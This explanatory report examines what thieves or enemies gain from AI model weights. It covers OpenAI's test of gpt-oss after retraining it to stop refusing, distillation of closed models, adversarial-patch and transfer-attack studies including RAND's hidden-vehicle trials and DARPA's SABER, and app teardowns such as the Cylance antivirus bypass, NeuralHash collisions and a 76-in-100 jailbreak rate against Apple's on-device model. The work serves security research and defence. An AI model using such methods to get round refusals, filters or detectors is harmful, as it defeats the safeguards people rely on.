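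According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach what OpenAI calls High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to its decision to publish.

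OpenAI wanted to release the model it was judging, so its conclusion deserves some caution. The comparison was strict in that the researchers retrained only gpt-oss and may have underestimated what adversaries could do with the other models. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-prepared adversary might have achieved more with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High level. Their result is an upper estimate for one model in 2025 and can't be applied to today's much stronger open-weight models.

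The study also provides evidence on whether filtering training data can protect a model. OpenAI had removed harmful material from the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. Halving some of the data had no clear effect on ability, although removing a subject more completely might.

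### What theft gains in late 2026

The value of a stolen model depends on what the thief could have obtained without stealing, and open-weight models are free to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind closed models.

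The gap changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release. The gap also depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on another index in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

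By these measures, a thief who stole the best public model would be about three months ahead of someone using the best open-weight one. Stealing an unreleased model would put the thief further ahead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and outsiders can't measure how much earlier.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities through queries alone, by training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of distilling models without permission since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, saving considerable time and money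 in developing their own models. They named Claude Fable 5 as a significant source of training data for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice, and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot has said that K3's gains came mainly from its original architecture. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports this denial and adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. That is weak evidence of independence, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so it would keep any gains K3 had made from copied answers.

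The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models, trained after that date, might explain the entry.

Whatever its true scale, distillation does not replace the rest of a developer's work. Even 100 billion copied tokens would be less than 1 percent of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. The copier still needs a capable model to train on the answers, and ends up with an imitation of the original. The American company can also interfere with distillation, which it cannot do once its weights are stolen. The agencies advise it to alter its answers subtly when it suspects copying.

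These alternatives matter less for a specialized military model. An army doesn't offer its target detector to the public, so an enemy has no service to query, and a public detector lacks the army's secret training. Capturing the model may be the only way to test it directly, for instance on pictures of the enemy's own vehicles.

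## Attack experiments: how far full access helps in finding weak points

An enemy who can run a captured detector on pictures of its own vehicles will find some weak points. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022), an article from the US Army's cyber institute, describes a hypothetical targeting system trained on tanks in desert camouflage, which might miss the same tanks in woodland colors. Someone who captured the system could discover this with a few photographs. Encrypting the weights would not prevent that discovery if the device still worked, because the holder could show it pictures and watch the output.

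Adversarial examples are harder to find this way because they exploit details of the model that nobody would guess. Experiments on them show how much access to the weights helps, though most were run entirely on a computer.

### Why the weights help

In most digital tests of adversarial examples, the altered input has to stay close to the original. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and f(x) the model's label for x, then x′ counts when

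f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the total difference in pixel values, and ε is the largest difference the researchers allow. In a famous case, color changes too slight for people to see made a model label a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. Attacks on physical objects usually use a visible patch or sticker, and the limit is on its size.

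Full access helps mainly because the holder can compute gradients. A color image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million numbers, and a single gradient calculation gives the effect of slightly changing each one. Estimating these effects through query access can take many queries. An earlier method that *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) used for comparison succeeded 55 percent of the time when allowed 150,000 queries. The holder of the weights can also check each result in private before using it.

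An attacker with no access to the target can build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it works on the target too. Researchers call this transfer. Attacks often transfer because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

### Success rates with and without the weights

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, tested full-access attacks on nine image classifiers of the kind used in phone apps. Phones usually store models in a format that can't calculate gradients, so the researchers first recovered a version of each model that could, then built attacks on it. They compared these with attacks transferred from similar public models that they had fine-tuned for the same tasks. The table shows how often untargeted attacks fooled five of the nine classifiers, counting only images that the classifier had labeled correctly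 before the attack. The larger change to the images was 100 times the size of the tiny one.

| Model's task | Recovered model, tiny change | Recovered model, larger change | Public substitute, larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 89.8% | 99.7% | 10.8% |
| Plants | 72.5% | 100.0% | 41.4% |
| Insects | 41.6% | 96.3% | 24.3% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 100.0% | 2.7% |
| Plant diseases | 0.8% | 100.0% | 2.0% |

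With the larger change, attacks built on the recovered model succeeded at least 96 percent of the time on all nine models, while those built on the substitute succeeded 2 to 41 percent of the time. The gap was wider for targeted attacks, where those built on the substitute never succeeded more than 11 percent of the time. The 89 percent success rate highlighted in the paper's abstract is for the tiny change on the general-object model, the most favorable case. On four of the nine models, the tiny change worked less than 3 percent of the time.

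*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, found a much smaller advantage. They trained a simple classifier that labeled 73 percent of small test images correctly, then attacked it five times, each time assuming the attacker knew something different.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack | Drop in percentage points |
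|---|---|---|
| The weights | 8% | 65 |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% | 63 |
| The architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| The training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

By this measure, an attacker who knew nothing did almost as much damage as a thief with the weights. Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues. The RAND team suggests that its image collection was so uniform that the attacker's substitute closely resembled the target. The team also used a one-step attack, whereas Zhou and colleagues adjusted each image over 400 steps. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* reports that one-step attacks succeed less often than gradual ones, so the RAND test may have made too little use of full access.

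*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports success rates mostly above 90 percent against a face-recognition model whose weights the attacker held. In one set of tests, the same attacks fooled other face-recognition models 33 to 90 percent of the time. Attacks that used information directly from those other models did better, so some contact with the target was more useful than the weights of a different model.

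Published transfer rates may also be too high. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) found that many studies claim to assume no knowledge of the target but break that assumption in their experiments. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer does not guarantee that a given attack will work. An adversary without the target model may learn that an attack has failed only after relying on it.

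How much capture helps depends on what the enemy could have used instead. In *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), attacks on ten Android models succeeded 23 percent of the time on average when the attacker had identified the public model the developer started from, and 7 percent of the time when the attacker used an unrelated one. Six of the ten models resisted every attack built on an unrelated model. If an army fine-tunes a popular public detector, an enemy who guesses which one already has part of what capture would provide. Capture adds more if the army trained its detector from scratch on unusual data, such as images from its own sensors.

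Attackers without the weights can also narrow the gap if they can query the model. *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021) reports an average attack success rate of 66.6 percent on ten apps. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of this research, the attack used the apps' answers to train substitute models. An army's enemy rarely has that kind of access.

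### RAND's attempt to hide a vehicle

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether such attacks would work in war. In their scenario, one side searches for a valuable vehicle using aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI analyzes all three, and people review what it finds. The other side, the attacker, wants the AI to miss the vehicle. The researchers left out decoys and assumed that the attacker could not tamper with images inside the searching side's computers, because an intruder who got that far could do worse things. The attacker therefore had to change something in the physical world.

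For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They trained three detectors and designed patches with complete knowledge of them, as an attacker with captured models could. Adding the patches to images digitally cut detection almost to zero in all three models. The printed patches worked only at low altitude. At 100 feet, they caused the detectors to identify the Jeep as two separate objects, but above roughly that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

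The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, which rules out moving vehicles. They add that even if a patch worked on 99 percent of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames look much alike, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the real gaps could be much longer.

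The detectors were also poor substitutes for military ones. None had a category for Jeeps, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The difference in distance matters more, because the study mainly concerned surveillance from thousands of feet up or many miles away, while a small attack drone films its target from close by in the last seconds of its flight. In the tests on the Jeep, patches could still confuse a detector at short range.

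The radar and speech tests compared attacks on AI with older kinds of deception. In a simulation, metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar detector's score from 57 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 100, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. The reflectors would also show up as bright spots and attract attention. In the speech test, software identified speakers of Mandarin correctly 82 percent of the time. An adversarial attack lowered this to 70 percent, adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the recording quality lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the adversarial attack because its inventors had designed it for transcription software.

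Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver, and cheaper methods often work better. Zhang's group thought speech systems were the most likely to become vulnerable in practice. The study's latest sources date from 2022.

### Designing an attack and delivering it

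This seems to contradict Comiter's paper for the Belfer Center, which called attacks "relatively easy to craft" for anyone who has the model. The RAND results are consistent with Comiter's claim about designing attacks, since the team nearly eliminated digital detection of objects when it had the weights. The team's objection concerns delivering them, because an enemy who captures a model no longer has to guess how it works but still cannot choose the angle, distance or light in which a drone sees a vehicle.

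The attacks in Comiter's own examples are easier to deliver. Drivers approach a stop sign along a known road and at short range, and a picture uploaded to a content filter reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it. Comiter also acknowledged that cameras can lose fine detail, so physical objects may need larger and coarser patterns. Some physical attacks still work as the viewpoint changes, such as a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier misclassified as a rifle from many angles, although a turtle filmed nearby is a much easier case than a truck seen from the air.

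### SABER, a test on real vehicles

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a program in 2025 to test attacks in more realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. Someone who captures a model can also see inside it, but can't control what other copies see in the field. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the risks to AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

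SABER, which stands for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, will pay a team of specialists to attack two existing systems. According to the program's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the team will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle and to make a small helicopter-type drone fail its missions. It may combine adversarial examples with hacking, radio interference and physical tricks. DARPA will score its effectiveness as

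R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle slowed from 20 to 10 miles an hour has a P of 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, and the θ's, which add up to one, weight the terms. A slow or expensive attack therefore scores poorly even if it works, which addresses the practical concerns that RAND raised.

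DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that attackers in the tests will have several levels of access, from full to almost none. If the same team attacked the same drone at each level, the difference between the team's scores would show how much the weights helped.

DARPA was still awarding contracts in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of an official notice, records an award of about $3.9 million to BAE Systems in February. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The public may never see the results, because the program is classified as Secret and DARPA must approve any publication.

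### Identical copies

Armies normally load the same weights onto every drone of a given type. Copies given the same image will produce practically the same answer, so a pattern that fools the captured drone should fool the rest, as long as their cameras capture it in a similar way. Human lookouts vary more, so a disguise that fools one may not fool another.

Closely related models can share weaknesses too. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, attacked ten models from iPhone apps whose format hides the weights from outsiders. They drew on a comparison of iPhone apps with their Android versions, whose models are often easy to read, and their attacks succeeded 75 percent of the time on average. Protecting one version of a model is therefore of limited use if a similar version is available elsewhere.

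Developers could prepare spare models and switch to one after a theft, so that the thief holds the wrong weights and has to rely on attacks that transfer from the stolen model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting their training data among three models. Accuracy under a transfer attack was 10 to 12 percent, compared with 8 percent for a single model whose weights the attacker held. The gain was small because each of the three models had learned from only a third of the data and was weaker as a result.

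Replacing a captured model with one trained on all the same data might not help much. In the RAND experiment, an attacker who built a new model from the same data and architecture lowered the target's accuracy by 63 points, only 2 fewer than with the actual weights. A captured model would resemble its replacement in much the same way, so attacks developed on it might still work. The experiment used a very simple classifier, and military models trained on the same data might differ more from each other. Still, a developer who suspects a capture would be safer changing the data or the design as well as retraining.

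### Other sensors, human checks and updates

A successful laboratory attack shows that a model misreads a certain kind of input, but not how often a weapon would miss its target, because the weapon may have other ways to detect the mistake. A printed pattern that confuses a camera, for example, doesn't affect radar. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of sensor, and DARPA expects SABER's attackers to deal with more than one. Small drones would benefit least from this, since Bastian lists cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, laser scanning and radar for SABER's ground vehicle, but only a camera and optional thermal imaging for its drone.

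Extra sensors can also fail together. In 2018, an Uber test car with radar, laser scanning and a camera killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Zhang and colleagues recount that the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross its path. The software combined its sensors' findings badly without any attack on the car.

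Human checks protect against some errors better than others. Starck and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in any military use of AI, and SABER will count an attack's effect on a human supervisor's decisions. But in RAND's scenario, people review only what the AI has detected. They could reject a false alarm, but if a patch hid a truck completely, they would have nothing to review. If a drone continues its attack after losing its radio link, no person can check what it does at that stage.

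Updates can remove a known weakness, as retraining did for the radar detector. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix would take days to weeks and installing it only hours. How long it takes to notice the problem is much less predictable, because an attack that hides something triggers no alarm. Comiter expected enemies to save such attacks for important moments, which would make them even harder to notice.

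## Teardowns of consumer products that carry their models

Anyone can buy a phone or install an antivirus program and examine the models inside it, even if the developers never published them. Some researchers have surveyed thousands of apps to see how many leave their weights readable. Others have taken apart a few famous products.

### Unprotected models in apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 apps that stored models on the phone, 602 of them without protection, so anyone with a copy of one of those 602 apps also had the weights. The study counted a model as protected only if its file appeared to be encrypted.

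Only 26 percent of the apps with models on Google Play protected them, compared with 66 percent in the Chinese store that supplied most of the sample. Many Chinese apps license face-recognition models from specialist companies such as SenseTime, whose business depends on those models, which may explain the difference. Of the apps that used SenseTime's software, 79 percent had protected models.

The researchers then tried to recover protected models, using deliberately simple methods. They chose 82 apps but could get the AI feature to run in only 29, partly because some apps required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62 percent, although the paper gives 66 percent and *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats that figure. Encryption often failed because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. It is unknown whether the same methods would have recovered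 models from the other 53 apps.

Because many apps license the same models, the 18 successes affected 347 apps, or 43 percent of those with protected models. The most widely shared protected model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps. More than 100 banking and loan apps used models on the phone, often to verify a customer's identity.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not realized the harm a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models. The fifth, whose encryption had failed, began work on stronger protection.

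Nayan, Guo and colleagues, in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), repeated the count on about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onward. They found about 16,500 model files, many of them duplicates. In November 2026, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, published a similar count for the models that Apple builds into its phones, tablets, computers and TV boxes. These models sort text messages, predict battery charging and analyze photos, among other jobs.

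| Study | What it counted | Number | Share with readable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Android apps with models | 1,468 | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues | Model files in those apps | 6,522 | 65% |
| Nayan and colleagues | Model files in Android apps | about 16,500 | 49% |
| Nayan and colleagues | The same files, counting identical ones once | about 3,000 | 34% |
| Agyemang and colleagues | Model files in Apple's system software | 1,137 | 32% |

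The studies drew on different stores and counted different things, so the table does not show a trend. But Nayan and colleagues found that the share of readable models in their sample rose between 2020 and 2023. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* still relied on their count in 2026, so the Android figures are at least three years old.

The Apple figure probably understates how much an outsider can read. On Android, the remaining files appeared to be encrypted, but Agyemang and colleagues found no encryption that they recognized in any of Apple's weight files. They counted a file as readable if a quick scan found ordinary numbers in it, and they read many of the others with software written for those formats. They therefore regard the count of 368 files (32 percent) as a minimum, although 43 of the 281 separate weight files it is based on passed the scan on weak evidence.

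Hu and colleagues found 1,883 models in 334 of the 2,907 iPhone apps they collected, and described Apple's model format as one that keeps trained weights from third parties. But Agyemang and colleagues converted 155 of Apple's own models into a form that ordinary development software could run. App makers can encrypt their models, so this may not work for every app.

### From a copied file to a working model

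Later attempts to recover encrypted models went less well than the first. Nayan and colleagues tried Sun's team's method on ten encrypted models and got nothing usable, for much the same practical reasons that had stopped Sun's team in most of its 82 apps. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that a published recovery method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in several real apps. Some of the recovered models lacked a description of their inputs and outputs, and others were invalid files. Success depends heavily on the app and on how much work the researchers put in.

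An unprotected file may still be hard to use if the holder doesn't know what its inputs and outputs mean, as Nayan and colleagues point out. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) reports that existing methods for generating adversarial examples worked directly on only 6.53 percent of 245 models collected from 62,583 apps. Its own approach raised this to 47.35 percent. Other researchers have had more success getting copied models to run. *NeuroDeX* cites a project that succeeded with 83 percent.

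Sun and colleagues describe a malware detector whose maker left the model readable but encrypted its list of input features, such as the permissions an app requests. The maker apparently assumed that nobody could use the model without that list. The researchers recovered the list and so learned what the detector looked at when it judged an app.

### Apple's message filter

Agyemang and colleagues learned the most about the models that sort text messages on iPhones. A companion file gave the threshold for the American English version, which labels a message as promotional only if it scores at least 0.85. The weights alone would not have revealed this number. With it, a spammer knows how far a message's score has to fall to avoid the label.

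In ordinary testing, the filters labeled eight or nine of ten invented phishing messages as transactional, the category for messages like order updates, so they do little to stop fraud. The version for Indian English classified all 20 test messages correctly, but changes invisible to a reader altered its answer on 13 of them. Both samples are tiny, and the researchers recorded only the model's labels, not where a real phone would have put the messages.

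The team could not find the component that turns an American English message into numbers, so they built a substitute, and their results for that version may not match the real product's. The Brazilian Portuguese filter classified only 11 of 20 messages correctly, about as many as guessing would. The researchers suspect that the component that represents its words is the cause. They measured accuracy on a Mac, and the filter may do better on a customer's phone. Someone in their position can't easily tell whether the model is poor or their copy is incomplete.

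Other companion data concerned Apple's development process. All 166 model bundles in a newer format carried internal build codes, which outsiders could use to match models across releases and spot unannounced ones. One description contained an internal storage address, but it gave the researchers no access. Many files were identical across products, including 22 shared by the iPhone and iPad.

The team told Apple about the build codes, the storage address and a crash in a hand-gesture model. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none of the findings crossed a security boundary, and the researchers agreed. They did not report the phishing results, which they regarded as a question of how well the filter works. Apple ships some models with system updates and others as separate downloads, so it could replace any of them.

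### Cylance's antivirus model

In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to get malicious programs past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry. The product used a neural network to judge whether a program was harmful. Skylight studied the model and the code that prepared files for it, and found a strong bias towards one video game. Adding text from the game to a malicious file could make the product rate the file as safe.

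The bias probably came from a decision by Cylance. According to SC Media, its programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of safe programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Skylight had therefore learned something about how Cylance built the product as well as how to fool it. Skylight found the bias by examining the weights and companion code together, and confirmed it by running the product on malicious files.

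The two companies disagreed about how well the trick worked. Skylight's summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports a 100 percent success rate on the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90 percent on a larger sample of 384. Cylance measured only 50 percent in its own tests and disputed Skylight's description of the trick as "universal." CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a security notice, concluded that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

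Skylight published without telling Cylance first, which Loeb (2019) objected to in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance sent customers an automatic update three days later. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and adjusted the model so that a few features could not dominate the score.

Cylance said this update fully fixed the problem. The CERT notice said the update should stop the specific text Skylight had used from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but that the remaining features almost certainly left room for manipulation.

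### Tesla's Autopilot

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported several attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Stickers on the road made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane, and the lab also tricked the automatic windshield wipers. In addition, the lab broke into the car's driver-assistance computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, an ordinary computer intrusion that did not depend on a mistake by an AI model.

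The lane result shows how the car used its model's output. The lab concluded that the car steered only by what its cameras recognized as lanes, and that the car needed to recognize when a lane led into oncoming traffic (quoted in Boing Boing, 2019). The road test could establish this without anyone reading the weights, though the lab's access to the car's computer may have helped it understand the system and plan the test.

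Tesla fixed the steering flaw with a software update, but MIT Technology Review reports that the company called the trick with the road and wipers unrealistic because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. That argument depends on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to a vehicle that drives itself. In a statement in InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla praised the lab's effort but said the report did not qualify for a reward.

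An update could also have addressed the lane problem, either by retraining the model or by making the car ignore lane markings that lead into oncoming traffic. The lab recommended the second option. Tesla did not mention any such change in its published replies.

### NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check iPhone users' photos for known images of child sexual abuse. Its NeuralHash model converts each picture into a 96-bit code, or hash, and similar pictures are supposed to get the same hash. Apple would then compare these hashes with those of the known images. Within weeks, a Reddit user reported finding a version of the model in iOS 14.3, which iPhones were already running, and rebuilt a working copy.

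The copy let anyone test the model. According to Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), early tests showed that it recognized resized or compressed pictures but not cropped or rotated ones. Hours after the copy appeared, someone produced a collision, two different pictures with the same hash. An attacker might send people innocent pictures whose hashes match those of illegal ones.

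AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports that Apple told reporters the extracted version was not final and would not be used in the system. Apple had also said that a test of 100 million images produced only three false matches with its database. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, then found two pairs of ordinary, unaltered pictures with identical hashes. It could not find out how many hashes Apple's database contained, and that number is needed to convert the three false matches into an error rate per comparison.

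The first artificial collisions came from having a copy of the model, but later work found collisions through ordinary testing on a large number of pictures, without knowledge of the model's design. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, used only pictures of faces and found several collisions after computing about 2¹⁶ (65,536) hashes. If hashes were spread evenly over all 2⁹⁶ possible values, a collision would be expected only after about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion). The model also often gave different hashes to pictures that should have matched.

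Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed. Apple can replace the model with a software update, but a new model would produce different hashes, so Apple would also have to recompute any database that used the old ones.

### Language models in browsers and phones

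The models in these earlier cases did narrow jobs, but some consumer products now include language models. beSpacific's *Chrome's AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026) relays a May 2026 report by The Verge that Google's Chrome browser was putting a 4 GB weights file on some users' computers when certain AI features were on. The file contains Gemini Nano, a small language model that helps with tasks such as spotting scams and drafting text. Users complained mainly about the lost storage space. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reports that Google responded by adding an option to delete the file.

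Someone has posted for download a version of Gemini Nano taken from Chrome, according to PromptLayer's *gemini-nano*. The entry describes a compact model with some training to follow instructions. Google may lose little from this. It publishes the weights of Gemma 4 and offers that model as Gemini Nano on supported Android phones, according to the model's documentation on Hugging Face. Someone who extracted it from a phone would learn little that they could not get from the published version.

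Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* says that the company regularly releases new versions of the model and that the browser checks for them each time it starts. Google can therefore fix the model in Chrome, but not in copies posted elsewhere.

In August 2024, the written instructions that Apple gives the language model in Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, became public through companion files. On Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), Willison was amused that they included the line "Do not hallucinate." The instructions showed which mistakes worried Apple, but not whether the model obeyed. Willison expected that people would easily trick the model into ignoring some of them.

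Researchers at RSAC later tested Apple's on-device language model, which other companies' apps can also use. They got around its protections in 76 of 100 tests, according to AppleInsider, and informed Apple in October 2025. That figure comes from testing the product with prompts. Apple can change the model and the filters around it through a system update.

### Which findings become public

Researchers tend to examine famous products, which attract readers and are easy to obtain. Packt Hub reports that Skylight chose Cylance because it was a leading company with a publicly available product. Skylight said it could do the same to any AI-based product of this kind, but it demonstrated the method on only one. Sun and colleagues also favored popular models when choosing which Chinese apps to test. An obscure product might have weaker protection because its maker has less money, or stronger protection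 because its model uses an unfamiliar format.

Successful attacks are also easier to publish than failed ones. Nayan and colleagues listed 25 published methods for stealing models, only 10 of which had public code. They reproduced the results of eight. Two of these relied on indirect signs, such as patterns of memory use, and neither worked on the models they had collected from real apps. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks on phone models in *SoK* and found that many depend on strong assumptions about how a device is set up.

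Criminals and companies that copy a rival's model hide what they find, so public reports miss some leaks. Sun and colleagues used only simple methods and considered their results a lower limit on how many models were at risk. Public reports can therefore show that a particular product leaked something, but not how often products leak or how much a determined attacker would find.

The case reports concentrate on weak points and on whether someone could copy the model. None describes an attempt to recover training data, so it is unknown whether Cylance's detector, Tesla's lane model or Apple's message filter retained recognizable training examples.

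## Captured military equipment, from missiles to AI-guided drones

Unlike researchers who take apart phone apps, armies that take apart an enemy's weapon usually don't publish what they find, so the public record consists of official statements, leaks and copies that appear years later. Comiter's advice to treat a captured AI system like a downed drone assumes that captors learn a lot from lost weapons. Four losses of American equipment, all before the war in Ukraine, show how much the captors gained and how long it took them.

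### Four American losses

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft, which were far ahead of its own bombers. In 1945, Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart and measured its pieces, flew another, and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than three years after the first landing. Soviet factories built more than 800 of them.

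The engineers couldn't copy everything. Soviet mills rolled aluminum in metric thicknesses, so the team had to recalculate much of the structure, and the Tu-4 came out somewhat heavier than the original. It had Soviet guns and a Soviet engine descended from American designs built under license. The engineers could learn what to make by measuring a part, but hundreds of factories had to work out how to make it. Historians know this case well because they can consult Soviet records and inspect the surviving Tu-4s in museums.

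The Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile, reached the Soviet Union through China. On September 24, 1958, Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese fighters, and at least one failed to explode. In the best-known account it lodged in a MiG-17, which flew home with it, while in others it fell to the ground. China eventually handed a missile over, and the Soviet copy, the K-13, was in service within about three years.

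Soviet engineers learned about missile design in general from the Sidewinder, as well as how to copy it. The engineer Gennady Sokolovsky later compared it to a university course, because it was so much simpler than the missiles his country was designing. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the Chinese delayed the handover and that part of the seeker was missing, which slowed his engineers. The K-13, the Soviet copy, also inherited the limits of the early Sidewinder, which worked only when a pilot fired it from behind the target. The captured missile did not show Soviet engineers how to build the better seekers that American engineers developed afterwards. The K-13 proves that the copying succeeded, but the story of how the Sidewinder reached Moscow relies on memoirs and retellings.

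A case from 2001 is more like the capture of an AI model, because the valuable part was information. On April 1, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals, and the American pilot landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew had about half an hour in the air to destroy the secret material on board. They threw documents into the sea and attacked equipment with an axe. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and returned the aircraft in pieces in July.

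A team from the Navy and the National Security Agency completed a damage assessment that month, which the news site The Intercept published in 2017 from files Edward Snowden had copied. The team questioned the crew to work out what had probably survived. The crew had no proper training in emergency destruction and had left classified material intact, including some about how the United States collected and analyzed foreign signals. An armed force can replace an encryption key within hours, but it can't undo an enemy's discovery of which enemy signals are being read.

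The assessment is an unusually good source because it was written for officials who needed the truth, not for the public, but it could describe only what China had the chance to learn. In 2010, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker that China had managed to analyze the aircraft's operating system and that American officials had realized this only in late 2008. Hersh relied on an unnamed former official, and neither government has confirmed the account. If it is right, the work may have taken several years.

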